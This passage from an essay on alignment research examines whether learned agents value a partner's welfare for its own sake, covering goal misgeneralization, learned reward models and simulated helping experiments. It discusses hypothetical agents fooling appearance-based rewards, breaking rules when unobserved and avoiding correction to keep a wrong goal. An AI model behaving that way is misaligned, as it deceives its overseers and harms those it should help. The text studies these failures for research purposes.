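The Possessor that could only observe the Partner's energy did no better at keeping the Partner alive than the one with no information. The Possessor that was coupled to the Partner but couldn't observe its energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. With both observation and coupling, the Possessor passed food more often when the Partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man found the same division between agents that helped and agents that didn't when the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of five positions, and when both agents could move in an open field.

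An agent can therefore have information about a need without valuing it, and can value a need it can't see. A probe for the Partner's energy might well be more accurate on the Possessor that let its Partner starve than on the one that fed its Partner without seeing that energy.

In these experiments, the simulator supplied the Partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man also tested Possessors that had to infer it from an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor learned a *decoder* that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to the Partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals. In the conditions where the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, it received the decoder's estimate.

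| Decoder | Observes only | Coupled only | Observes and coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder more than doubled survival when the Possessor both observed the Partner and was coupled to it, but made little difference when the Possessor only observed. Better information about the Partner's need helped the Partner only if that need affected the Possessor's reward. The Possessor helped somewhat even with an untrained decoder. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this, and think this may be because energy varies continuously in the simulated world.

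The agents that only observed didn't help, which isn't very surprising. Their reward had no term for the Partner, and in the two simpler worlds the Partner could do nothing for them. In the open field, an agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it, so a living partner was of some use. But the chance of an accident was only 0.0005 at each step. With a discount of 0.99, a possible future rescue is worth roughly 0.0005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.05 times as much as a rescue now. This gives an agent only a weak reason to keep its partner alive, and the uncoupled agents may not have learned it.

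### An agent whose coupling can be cut

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Aishik Sanyal reproduces this contrast in an agent small enough to inspect completely. It doesn't learn. Instead, its planner imagines what would happen after each possible sequence of actions and chooses the one with the best score. The partner's need enters through one equation:

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

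An agent's distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a fixed target, and it is zero when the energy is at or above the target. The partner's distress depends on the agent's estimate of the partner's energy. The number λ sets the strength of the coupling. The planner then scores only the agent's own predicted state:

score = 2.0V − 1.2A − 0.8N − 0.4B

V is *valence*, roughly how good the agent's condition is, and A is *arousal*. Both depend on B, the coupled distress, and on the gap between the agent's predicted and actual energy. N measures how strongly recent signals persist. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare.

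In the simplest task, the agent has one piece of food and can eat it, pass it to its partner or do nothing. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. If the agent eats, they end with 0.79 and 0.19. If it passes the food, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. The food would give either of them about the same amount of energy, so the agent passes it only if it weighs the partner's distress nearly as heavily as its own. Sanyal calculates that the agent switches from eating to passing at a λ of about 0.91.

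The table shows how much each part of the score favours passing over eating. The contribution from N is zero in both cases.

| Coupling | Valence | Arousal | Coupled distress | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −0.500 | +0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 | eat |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | −0.031 | +0.077 | pass |

Even with strong coupling, passing the food scores slightly worse than eating it on valence and on coupled distress. The agent passes the food because doing so lowers its arousal enough to make up the difference.

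Sanyal then lesioned the coupled agent in three ways. A *sham* lesion left the coupling working, and the agent kept helping. Switching the coupling off stopped the helping and returned the total to −0.400. A *shuffled-partner* lesion kept the coupling but fed it the wrong energy for the partner, which also stopped the helping. The planner, available actions and scoring rule stayed the same, so the change in behaviour must have come from the coupling. The shuffled-partner lesion also shows that an extra source of distress isn't enough to make the agent share. The agent uses the signal's information about its partner, and that information has to be accurate.

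The lesions had the same effects in a longer task, where the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. The coupled agent delivered the food at step 9, which left the partner with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02 and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745. When living and moving used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough for the agent to help. When they used a medium or high amount, it didn't help at any λ Sanyal tried, up to 1. Someone who watched the agent only in those harsher worlds would have to read its equations to tell whether it was coupled to its partner.

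Sanyal points out that the comparison with the uncoupled agent is limited, because setting λ to 0 removes the only path by which information about the partner can affect the score. The uncoupled agent therefore can't respond to its partner's need, and the result doesn't show that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system. Agent S is a simple counterexample, since it observes its partner's health and protects it for the sake of the food.

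### When prediction is enough for cooperation

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated learning about a partner from valuing what happens to it. Their agents use *active inference*, a framework in which an agent keeps a model of its world and chooses actions by the outcomes and information it expects. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. If both cooperate in a round, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Leaving aside a bonus for learning about the partner, each agent tries to maximise

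(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

Here λ is the weight on the partner's payoff. Some agents also learned about their partner during the game, including how cooperative it was and how much it valued the agent's payoff.

Learning about the partner increased cooperation a little when the agent already gave its partner some weight. With a partner whose λ was 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds for an agent with a λ of 0.4, the largest gain, and from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent with a λ of 0.2. Two agents with a λ of 0 almost never cooperated with each other, with or without learning, while two with a λ of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that learning about a partner doesn't replace valuing its outcomes.

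However, these agents considered only one round at a time. In a single round, defecting always has the higher payoff, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Even a selfish agent that predicted its partner's move perfectly would have had no reason to cooperate, apart from what it might learn by doing so. The comparison therefore has much the same limit as Sanyal's.

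Planning ahead can provide that reason. Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents against *tit-for-tat*, a partner that copies the agent's previous move. An agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when it considered one round and 94.7% when it considered two. Its λ hadn't changed, so the increase came from foreseeing that the partner would reward cooperation in the next round.

The payoffs imply that an agent with a λ of 0 could cooperate for this reason alone, although this is a calculation, not a reported experiment. Suppose its partner plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns the agent 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6, so it should cooperate now. If it makes a new two-round plan before every move, it will keep postponing the defection and continue to cooperate. Like S, it would treat its partner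 well purely as a means.

An agent can also value its partner's payoff even when doing so clearly hurts its own payoff. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. It earned 0 per round while the partner earned 5.

### Is a coupled agent only seeking relief?

When Sanyal's agent passes food to its partner, its score improves because its own internal state changes. A sceptic could say that the agent feeds its partner for the same reason people take painkillers. Psychologists have tested a similar suspicion about people by giving them an easy way to avoid seeing someone else suffer. For a simulated agent, we can work out from the equations what it would do if it had such an escape.

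Suppose the agent could blind itself by setting its estimate of its partner's energy to the target. Sanyal didn't give the agent this option, so what follows is a derivation and not an experimental result. The partner's distress, as the agent estimates it, would be zero, and the coupling equation would become

coupled distress = own distress + λ × 0 = own distress

Let s be the target, and suppose that it is above 0.79 and that the agent's other estimates are accurate. If the agent passes the food, its coupled distress is

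(s − 0.54) + λ(s − 0.44)

If the agent blinds itself and eats, its coupled distress is only s − 0.79, because eating has reduced its own shortfall and it no longer registers its partner's. The agent will therefore blind itself and leave its partner hungry, provided that blinding itself carries no penalty, its planner can predict the effect, and lower distress means a better score. The last condition is plausible but not certain, because valence and arousal also depend on errors in the agent's predictions.

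Stronger coupling would make this worse. An agent that blinds itself removes λ times its partner's distress, so a larger λ would give it more reason both to help its partner and to stop registering the partner's need.

Looking away wouldn't always relieve the agent's distress, though. If the agent kept its last estimate of 0.20 when it stopped looking, its distress would remain. To escape, it would have to forget that its partner was hungry or come to believe, falsely, that its partner wasn't.

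The same problem can arise for C, depending on what triggers its reward. C's reward depends on its partner's actual health. Curing an ill partner brings C 1.8, minus 1 for performing the cure, while putting a picture of a healthy partner in front of its own camera would bring nothing, so C cures the partner. If the designer had instead rewarded C for each step at which its partner *looked* healthy on the camera, the picture would bring 1.8 with nothing subtracted. This version of C would use the picture and leave its partner ill, unless more than 1 were subtracted for using the picture.

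Until a picture becomes available, the two versions of C behave identically, and both critics assign a healthy partner a value of 2.0. A more capable C is more likely to find a way to change appearances, just as a more capable S is more likely to find its own food. Either ability could end the agent's reason to help.

In most of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Possessor's reward depended on the Partner's true energy, so a false belief about that energy wouldn't have increased the reward. When the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy, its reward depended on the decoder's estimate instead. The decoder learned only to estimate the Possessor's own energy accurately, so the Possessor couldn't earn more by learning to misread its Partner. But if the Possessor had been able to change the Partner's expression without feeding the Partner, it could have earned the same reward.

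One reply to the sceptic is that every motive acts through the agent's own states, so acting through them doesn't make a motive selfish. A partner's hunger can't change what an agent does unless something inside the agent registers it. If that were enough to make the motive selfish, no agent, human or simulated, could ever care about another.

This reply is right about where a motive has to be, but the agent's aim still matters. Albarracin and colleagues' agents also represent their partner's payoff with internal numbers, but they compare actions by using those numbers as predictions of what the partner will get. If such an agent considered replacing its predictions with more pleasant ones, it would predict, using its current ones, that the partner would be no better off. It would have no distress to relieve, so it would gain nothing from the change.

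Sanyal's planner, by contrast, predicts and compares the agent's own future states. He distinguishes it from a planner whose score includes a term for the partner's welfare, and argues that coupling is not equivalent to adding such a reward. He is right that they differ, but the difference makes his agent more vulnerable to the sceptic's objection. If the added term depended on the partner's true energy and had enough weight, an agent would still score worse by blinding itself and eating the food than by passing it. Without such a term, the agent protects its partner only as long as it has no easier way to reduce its own distress.

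An investigator could test for this difference between the two versions of C by placing a picture of a healthy partner in front of an ill one and comparing the critics' outputs. An accurate critic would add nothing for the picture if the reward depended on actual health, and 2.0 if it depended on appearance. The test works only if the agent can tell the picture from a real partner and its critic has learned how such a picture affects the reward. If neither critic was trained on such pictures, both may add 2.0.

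## Can what an agent pursues differ from its reward and its critic?

Reading a critic to predict how an agent will treat its partner makes sense only if the agent's choices follow the critic's values. In some designs, the agent uses the critic to make every choice. In others, it uses the critic only during training, and afterwards it may pursue something that neither its critic nor its reward favours.

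### What the critic does after training

In an agent with a separate actor and critic, the difference that corrects the critic after each step (the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one) commonly trains the actor too. If the difference is positive, training makes the action more likely in that state. Suppose S has never cured an ill partner, and its critic gives the state with an ill partner a value of 0. One day S tries a cure, which reduces its reward by 1. The critic gives the state with a healthy partner a value of 2.0, so with γ = 0.9 the difference is −1 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 0 = 0.8, and S becomes more likely to cure its partner next time. If the critic gave the partner's health no value, the difference would be −1, and S would become less likely to try again.

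Once training ends, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so the designer can delete the critic or replace its output with random numbers without changing the agent's behavior.

An agent that plans uses its critic to choose each action. It predicts the state each option would lead to, adds the expected reward to the critic's value for that state, and picks the option with the highest total. For S, curing the partner again scores 0.8, and leaving it ill scores 0. If an investigator halves the critic's value for a healthy partner, from 2.0 to 1.0, the score for curing falls to −0.1. The planner then immediately stops curing its partner, while a trained actor carries on. An investigator could use a change like this to find out how much an agent relies on its critic.

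Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, explains how an agent chooses using its current values. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that idea by his current values, which are about the real moon. One reader replied that people fail at this all the time. Still, if an agent does plan this way, its critic's value for a partner's health should be a good guide to how it acts, at least if its predictions are good.

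If an agent has a trained actor, its critic is evidence of what the actor was trained to do, but the actor may have learned something else.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such a difference in the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

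The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In a new situation, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough to teach robust skills, and a substitute goal, or *proxy*, that matches the reward in training but not in the new situation. Running right was a proxy in CoinRun because it always led to the coin during training. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

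The coin still influenced the agents somewhat, since they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. They learned to pursue the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, although the later experiments on minimax regret suggest that such a small share isn't always enough.

Langosco and colleagues then showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the output, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They accept that these maps alone can't rule out some effect of the coin.

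Up to this point, the actor and the critic could have learned the same thing, since running right leads to the wall. To test whether they had, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's output was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent acting on those values would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing being at the wall and the actor moving right.

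The critic had not been trained on the space beyond the wall, so its lower values there were extrapolations. The actor kept going past the wall whether or not those values were accurate. The two diverged even though they shared the layers that process the image, so an investigator can't assume that parts of the same network have learned the same goal.

The critic would have affected the actor again if training had resumed in these levels. If the critic's output fell from 9 at the wall to 5 beyond it, running through the wall would score 0 + 0.999 × 5 − 9, or about −4, using the researchers' discount of 0.999. Training would then make the actor less likely to run through. At first, this would have led the actor to stop at the wall, even though the coin was elsewhere, and only the reward from finding coins could have corrected both the actor and the critic.

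### Keys that open nothing

A second experiment addresses the question of means and ends more directly. Langosco and colleagues built a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached, and if it reached a chest while holding a key, the chest opened and the key was used up. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

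The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they even tried to reach the keys shown in their inventory in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests remained unopened.

In training, an agent that pursued every key would have done as well as one that pursued only useful keys. An agent also finds a key sooner and more often than it opens a chest, which may have made keys easier to learn to pursue. Keys were never part of the reward, yet the agents kept seeking them even when the keys were useless. Keys therefore pass the test for an end in the decision sense, although they began as a means.

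These agents got no further training with surplus keys, so the experiment doesn't show whether the keys would have remained an end. The reward might have corrected the agents slowly, since with a discount of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5%. The researchers measured the critic only in CoinRun, so we don't know whether the critic in the maze gave surplus keys any value or only the actor had learned to collect them.

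### Helping after it stops paying

For S, a healthy partner is like a key, because in training S never had to distinguish a healthy partner from a useful one. If S no longer needs its partner but its actor has stopped learning, S may keep helping, and you couldn't tell this from its reward function. A copy of its critic, corrected by training on what happens when the partner is no longer useful, would assign the partner's health a value of 0, which would wrongly suggest that S was about to abandon its partner.

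Misgeneralization could just as easily hurt the partner. S's actor might have learned to carry food to the place where its partner usually sits, as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right. If the partner moved, S would keep leaving food in the old spot. Someone watching might think S had stopped caring or was incompetent.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is only reacting to what is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and the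 researchers say that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into it, which is a problem for studying whether one agent helps another.

C can also learn the wrong goal. Suppose C's partner hums when healthy and is silent when ill. C gets its reward for its partner's health, but in training it could do equally well by seeking the hum. If someone then gives C a toy that makes an ill partner hum, C may use the toy and leave its partner ill.

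The reward function alone doesn't show which of these goals C will learn. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so they had learned to follow colour more than shape, although the reward favoured neither.

A C that has learned to seek humming looks like the version of C whose reward depended on how its partner appeared on camera, but the two differ once learning continues. The C that learned to seek humming gets no reward while the toy keeps an ill partner humming, so its critic's estimate for this state starts at 2.0 and falls by 1% with each update, as S's did for a useless partner. Curing the partner scores 0.8, while using the toy carries no penalty and scores 0.9 times the estimate. If C acts on these values, it will prefer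 the toy until the estimate falls below about 0.89, which takes 81 updates. The partner stays ill until then, when C cures it. If the reward had been for humming, the estimate would have stayed at 2.0 and C would have kept using the toy.

Further learning may also fail to change behaviour that doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If feeding its partner doesn't reduce S's reward, the critic will learn that the partner's health is now worth 0, but training won't particularly push the actor to stop, because stopping wouldn't increase the reward. Many training methods, including the one Langosco and colleagues used, give a small bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, which would probably remove the habit eventually.

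### A reward that keeps correcting what was learned

Byrnes studies a hypothetical AI that would never stop learning and would work like the human brain, which he regards as a form of actor-critic learning combined with planning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes the process that learns about the world and finds plans from the process that uses an innate reward function to adjust what the agent wants. In humans, that function makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and some social experiences rewarding. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while enjoying a new activity gives them a new desire.

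In Byrnes's account, the second process keeps pushing the agent's desires to match the reward function more closely. The agent can be left with a misgeneralized goal if this process does too little, and learns to exploit every flaw in the reward if it does too much. For example, an AI rewarded for people's signs of happiness could learn to force people to show them, or to alter people so that they show more of them.

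Whether continued learning helps the partner therefore depends on the reward.

| Agent | If learning stops | If learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| S, which no longer needs its partner | may keep helping | stops if helping reduces its reward |
| C, rewarded for health but seeking the hum | may leave an ill partner humming | learns to cure it |
| C, rewarded for the hum | may leave an ill partner humming | gets better at producing the hum |

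This is part of Byrnes's case for building social drives into the reward. Without them, later learning could remove any kindness that an agent had learned for other reasons. He also argues that the reward must depend on what the agent is thinking, not only on what others can observe. If an agent loses reward for breaking rules only when someone catches it, it will learn that it can gain by breaking them unnoticed.

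He illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him worse and worse bargains. Eventually it offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever know. The thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, so pressing the button would have a consequence for him even though he will never meet them.

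That explanation has to account for how compassion survives when hurting an absent person brings only benefits. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise when another person is involved, but that the learning rate is zero unless it detects someone actually present. Thinking about an absent person still triggers this learned recognition. This would explain why cheating an absent friend doesn't teach most people that the friend's feelings don't matter.

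In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that he overstated the connection between pausing such updates and being kind, since pausing them can also preserve a phobia. He now thinks the important part of the aliens example is that the reward depends on the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy.

A reward that depends on a belief again raises the worry that an agent will blind itself to its partner's hunger. Byrnes's moon example partly answers this worry, because an agent that plans with its current values has a reason to reject self-deception. But if the agent came to hold a comforting false belief by accident, the resulting reward could change those protective values and teach it to seek more such beliefs.

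Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether to let an agent keep learning from its reward. If it does, it eventually finds cases where the reward differs from what its designers meant, but if the learning stops, its values gradually lose their original meaning as the world and the agent's understanding of it change. He finds neither option comfortable, but leans towards letting the learning continue and relying on the agent's foresight to protect what it values.

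People sometimes protect their values this way. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An S that had grown attached to its partner and understood how it learned might likewise avoid experiences that would weaken the attachment. It would then keep helping for longer than we would expect from its reward function. But an agent that had learned to seek humming could avoid correction in the same way, and its partner would stay ill.

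Nobody has built the kind of AI discussed here, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have a complete plan for making it safe. One reader of his 2025 essay also doubts that innate social drives explain as much of morality as Byrnes thinks. The reader points out that people accepted slavery for most of history, even when they saw enslaved people suffer every day. On this view, much of people's concern for others comes from culture and reasoning, which later change what they feel. If so, an agent with human-like drives in its reward might still care about very few others.

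### A learned reward that replaces the original

Rewards from other people stop when those people leave, but a child whose parents praise it for sharing usually keeps sharing when they are away. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that the learner builds an internal model of the praise and uses it as a substitute, and they tested this with simulated agents.

In the first task, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A trip of four forward steps therefore earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there, but −0.18 after the caregiver leaves. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square.

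Another agent had a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. Its total reward at each step was

Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. This agent kept going to the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

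An agent could also keep learning from its internal reward after the caregiver was gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and then gave them grids with five obstacles. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did better than frozen copies, and did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's true rewards.

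The researchers then tried the same thing with helping. A boulder blocked another player's path to the green square, and the agent could pick it up and move it. The caregiver rewarded the agent only when the other player reached the square. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The ordinary agent stopped helping, while the one with the internal reward kept helping in new grids. The other player did nothing but head for the square whenever a path was open, so it could not help the agent in return.

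This is compatible with Byrnes's account, in which the reward can always correct learned desires. When the caregiver left, the agent had a new reward for the same outcome, because the designers let the model take over. The agent kept helping for much the same reason that C would, although it had acquired this part of its reward by learning.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025), Byrnes sketches a similar process in animals, by which a newly hatched goose might come to follow its mother. A crude innate detector marks whatever looks roughly like a mother, which can include a boot or a box. Over a few hours, a second detector learns to recognise that object in more detail. It then stops learning permanently, and its output becomes part of the bird's reward. Byrnes presents this mechanism as plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it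 is correct.

If nothing corrects a learned reward, it can preserve mistakes as well as kindness. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the model wrongly rewarded. An agent with a poor internal model of its partner's welfare could likewise collect increasing reward while the partner became worse off.

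What the caregiver chooses to reward also matters. If the caregiver praised the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, the agent would learn that moving boulders is the goal, unless it could also work out what the praise was for. It might then move boulders that were in nobody's way, much as the agents in the maze collected keys that opened nothing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that praise at that moment might nonetheless seem more natural, since the agent's part is then finished.

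The same mechanism could turn S into C. Suppose a designer gives S an internal model, trains it to predict the food S's partner brings, and uses its predictions as S's reward once the deliveries stop. If the model's input shows whether the partner is healthy but not whether food has arrived, its most accurate prediction for a healthy partner is the average, 0.2 a step. S would then get 0.2 for every step at which its partner was healthy, which is C's reward. If the input did show the food, the model would learn to reward food instead, and S would lose its reason to help when the deliveries stopped.

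## What can a learned reward model show about ends and means?

Unlike a critic, a reward model is supposed to give the reward for the current step without forecasting what follows. So any weight it gives to a partner's health should indicate that the partner's health is an end in the reward sense. An accurate reward model for S would give no reward for the partner's health, while one for C would give 0.2 whenever the partner is healthy.

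Whether a reward model works this way depends on what it learned from. Some learn from recorded rewards, as the internal model in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. For S, such a model should credit food if its input shows the food. Other reward models learn from choices between outcomes rather than from rewards, and people's choices usually depend on what they expect to happen next.

### Choices that include a forecast

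In the usual method, someone watches two short recordings of behaviour, or *clips*, and picks the better one. The designer then trains a network to assign a reward to each step, so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. The method assumes that

probability of choosing clip A over clip B = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ turns a difference into a probability. Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

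According to this formula, people ignore whatever would happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, find this implausible. Someone who only wants to win at chess will still tend to prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. They suggest that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

total reward in the clip + V(last state)

Here V is the reward that the person expects to follow, and it may be wrong.

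*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) works out what happens when people choose this way but the designer still uses the usual formula. In its example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, a helpful assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

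Marklund and colleagues' main result on reward learning is a proof that the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant when the clips being compared last one step, the shortest possible length, and start from the same state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The usual formula has no term for those values, so the network can reproduce the choices only by using each state's value as its reward.

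Suppose someone chooses between clips exactly as S would, using S's reward and an accurate forecast. In one clip the partner ends up permanently healthy, in the other it ends up permanently ill, and no food arrives in either. The healthy ending scores 2.0 more, so this person picks it 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices then gives a healthy partner 2.0 more than an ill one. An investigator who inspected the model would conclude that S is rewarded for its partner's health, at ten times the reward per step that C actually receives for it. A model fitted to C's choices would give the same difference of 2.0.

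The theorem requires unlimited data, choices that follow the bootstrapped return, and enough comparisons to link every pair of states through a chain. The reward model's rewards must also depend only on the state, not on the action the agent takes there.

A new agent trained on the model fitted to S's choices gets a reward of 2.0 for every step at which its partner is healthy. With a discount of 0.9, the partner's health is worth 2.0/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to it. The partner's health was a means for S, but in the reward sense it is an end for the new agent. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar idea in evolutionary biology, where people's desires for food and play seem to be built in although they contribute only indirectly to genetic fitness. So the model gives an investigator the wrong idea about S, but it correctly describes what the new agent is rewarded for.

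### Longer clips

With longer clips, the fitted reward mixes reward and value in proportions that depend on clip length. Suppose each clip lasts n steps, the partner is healthy throughout one clip and ill throughout the other, and the reward model takes both health and food as inputs. For S, a healthy clip scores 1 for each delivery, plus 2.0 for what should follow the clip. A food reward of 1 accounts for the deliveries, but the model can fit the other 2.0 only by spreading it over the n healthy steps, which gives health a reward of 2.0/n. For C, each healthy step also brings a real reward of 0.2, so the model gives health a reward of 0.2 + 2.0/n.

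| Steps in each clip | Fitted reward for health, from S's choices | Fitted reward for health, from C's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With ten-step clips, the model fitted to S's choices gives health a reward of 0.2 per step, which is C's true reward. A single model doesn't show how much of its weight on health came from the forecast, but an investigator could expose the error by fitting a second model to longer clips. As the clips get longer, the reward fitted to S's choices falls towards 0, while the reward fitted to C's falls towards 0.2.

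### How a small error can change what an agent does

A small reward for a means may seem harmless, since it rewards progress towards the end. To see when it isn't, Marklund and colleagues define *conflation*. A fitted reward conflates reward and value if

c × fitted reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k allow for a change of scale or a constant shift, neither of which affects which behaviour is best here. The *degree of conflation*, β, measures how far the fitted reward has moved towards the value function. For one-step clips, β is 1.

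The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large reward, M. At each step, the agent can stay or try to move. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental goal only with a small probability, ε. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The agent aims for the highest average reward per step, without discounting, so it should always move.

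If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state and spends one step at each goal. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose a reward model gets one number wrong and gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this model, always moving earns an average of 105/102, or about 1.03, per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. An agent trained on the model will go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Even a fitted reward of 1 for the instrumental goal would be enough to make the agent stay, because always moving would then earn an average of only 101/102 per step.

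A small amount of conflation is enough to produce such an error. The instrumental goal is one step from the large reward, so its value is about 97 above the common state's. With β = 0.03, its fitted reward is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9, so the agent stays there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When the fitted reward is the value function itself and ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01.

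They have proved this only for the three-state example, and they doubt that real reward models are exact mixtures of reward and value. But they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to high-reward states and can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but low reward. They find both features in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for this game, and it stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely.

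An agent meant to help others could get stuck in the same way. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the reward model gives credit for these short exercises, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the exercises than by curing anyone. So conflation benefits the partner if the model treats the partner's health, which was only a means, as an end, but not if it rewards steps towards that health.

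### Choices based on regret

Another account of how people choose makes the error look less serious. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people compare clips by *regret*, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. If so, the usual method learns the *optimal advantage* of each action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because the optimal advantage is a shaped version of the true reward.

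Curing an ill partner earns S or C 0.8 more reward overall than leaving it ill, so both fitted models assign 0 to curing it and −0.8 to leaving it ill. An investigator could easily read the −0.8 as a dislike of neglect, although for S it comes from losing food.

In a world without chance, regret and the bootstrapped return lead to the same choices if both clips start in the same state and the forecasts are accurate. The two groups reach different conclusions partly because their reward models have different inputs. A model that takes the action as input can penalise a bad action. The model in Marklund and colleagues' theorem takes only the state, so it has to reward the state itself, and an agent can collect that reward by staying there.

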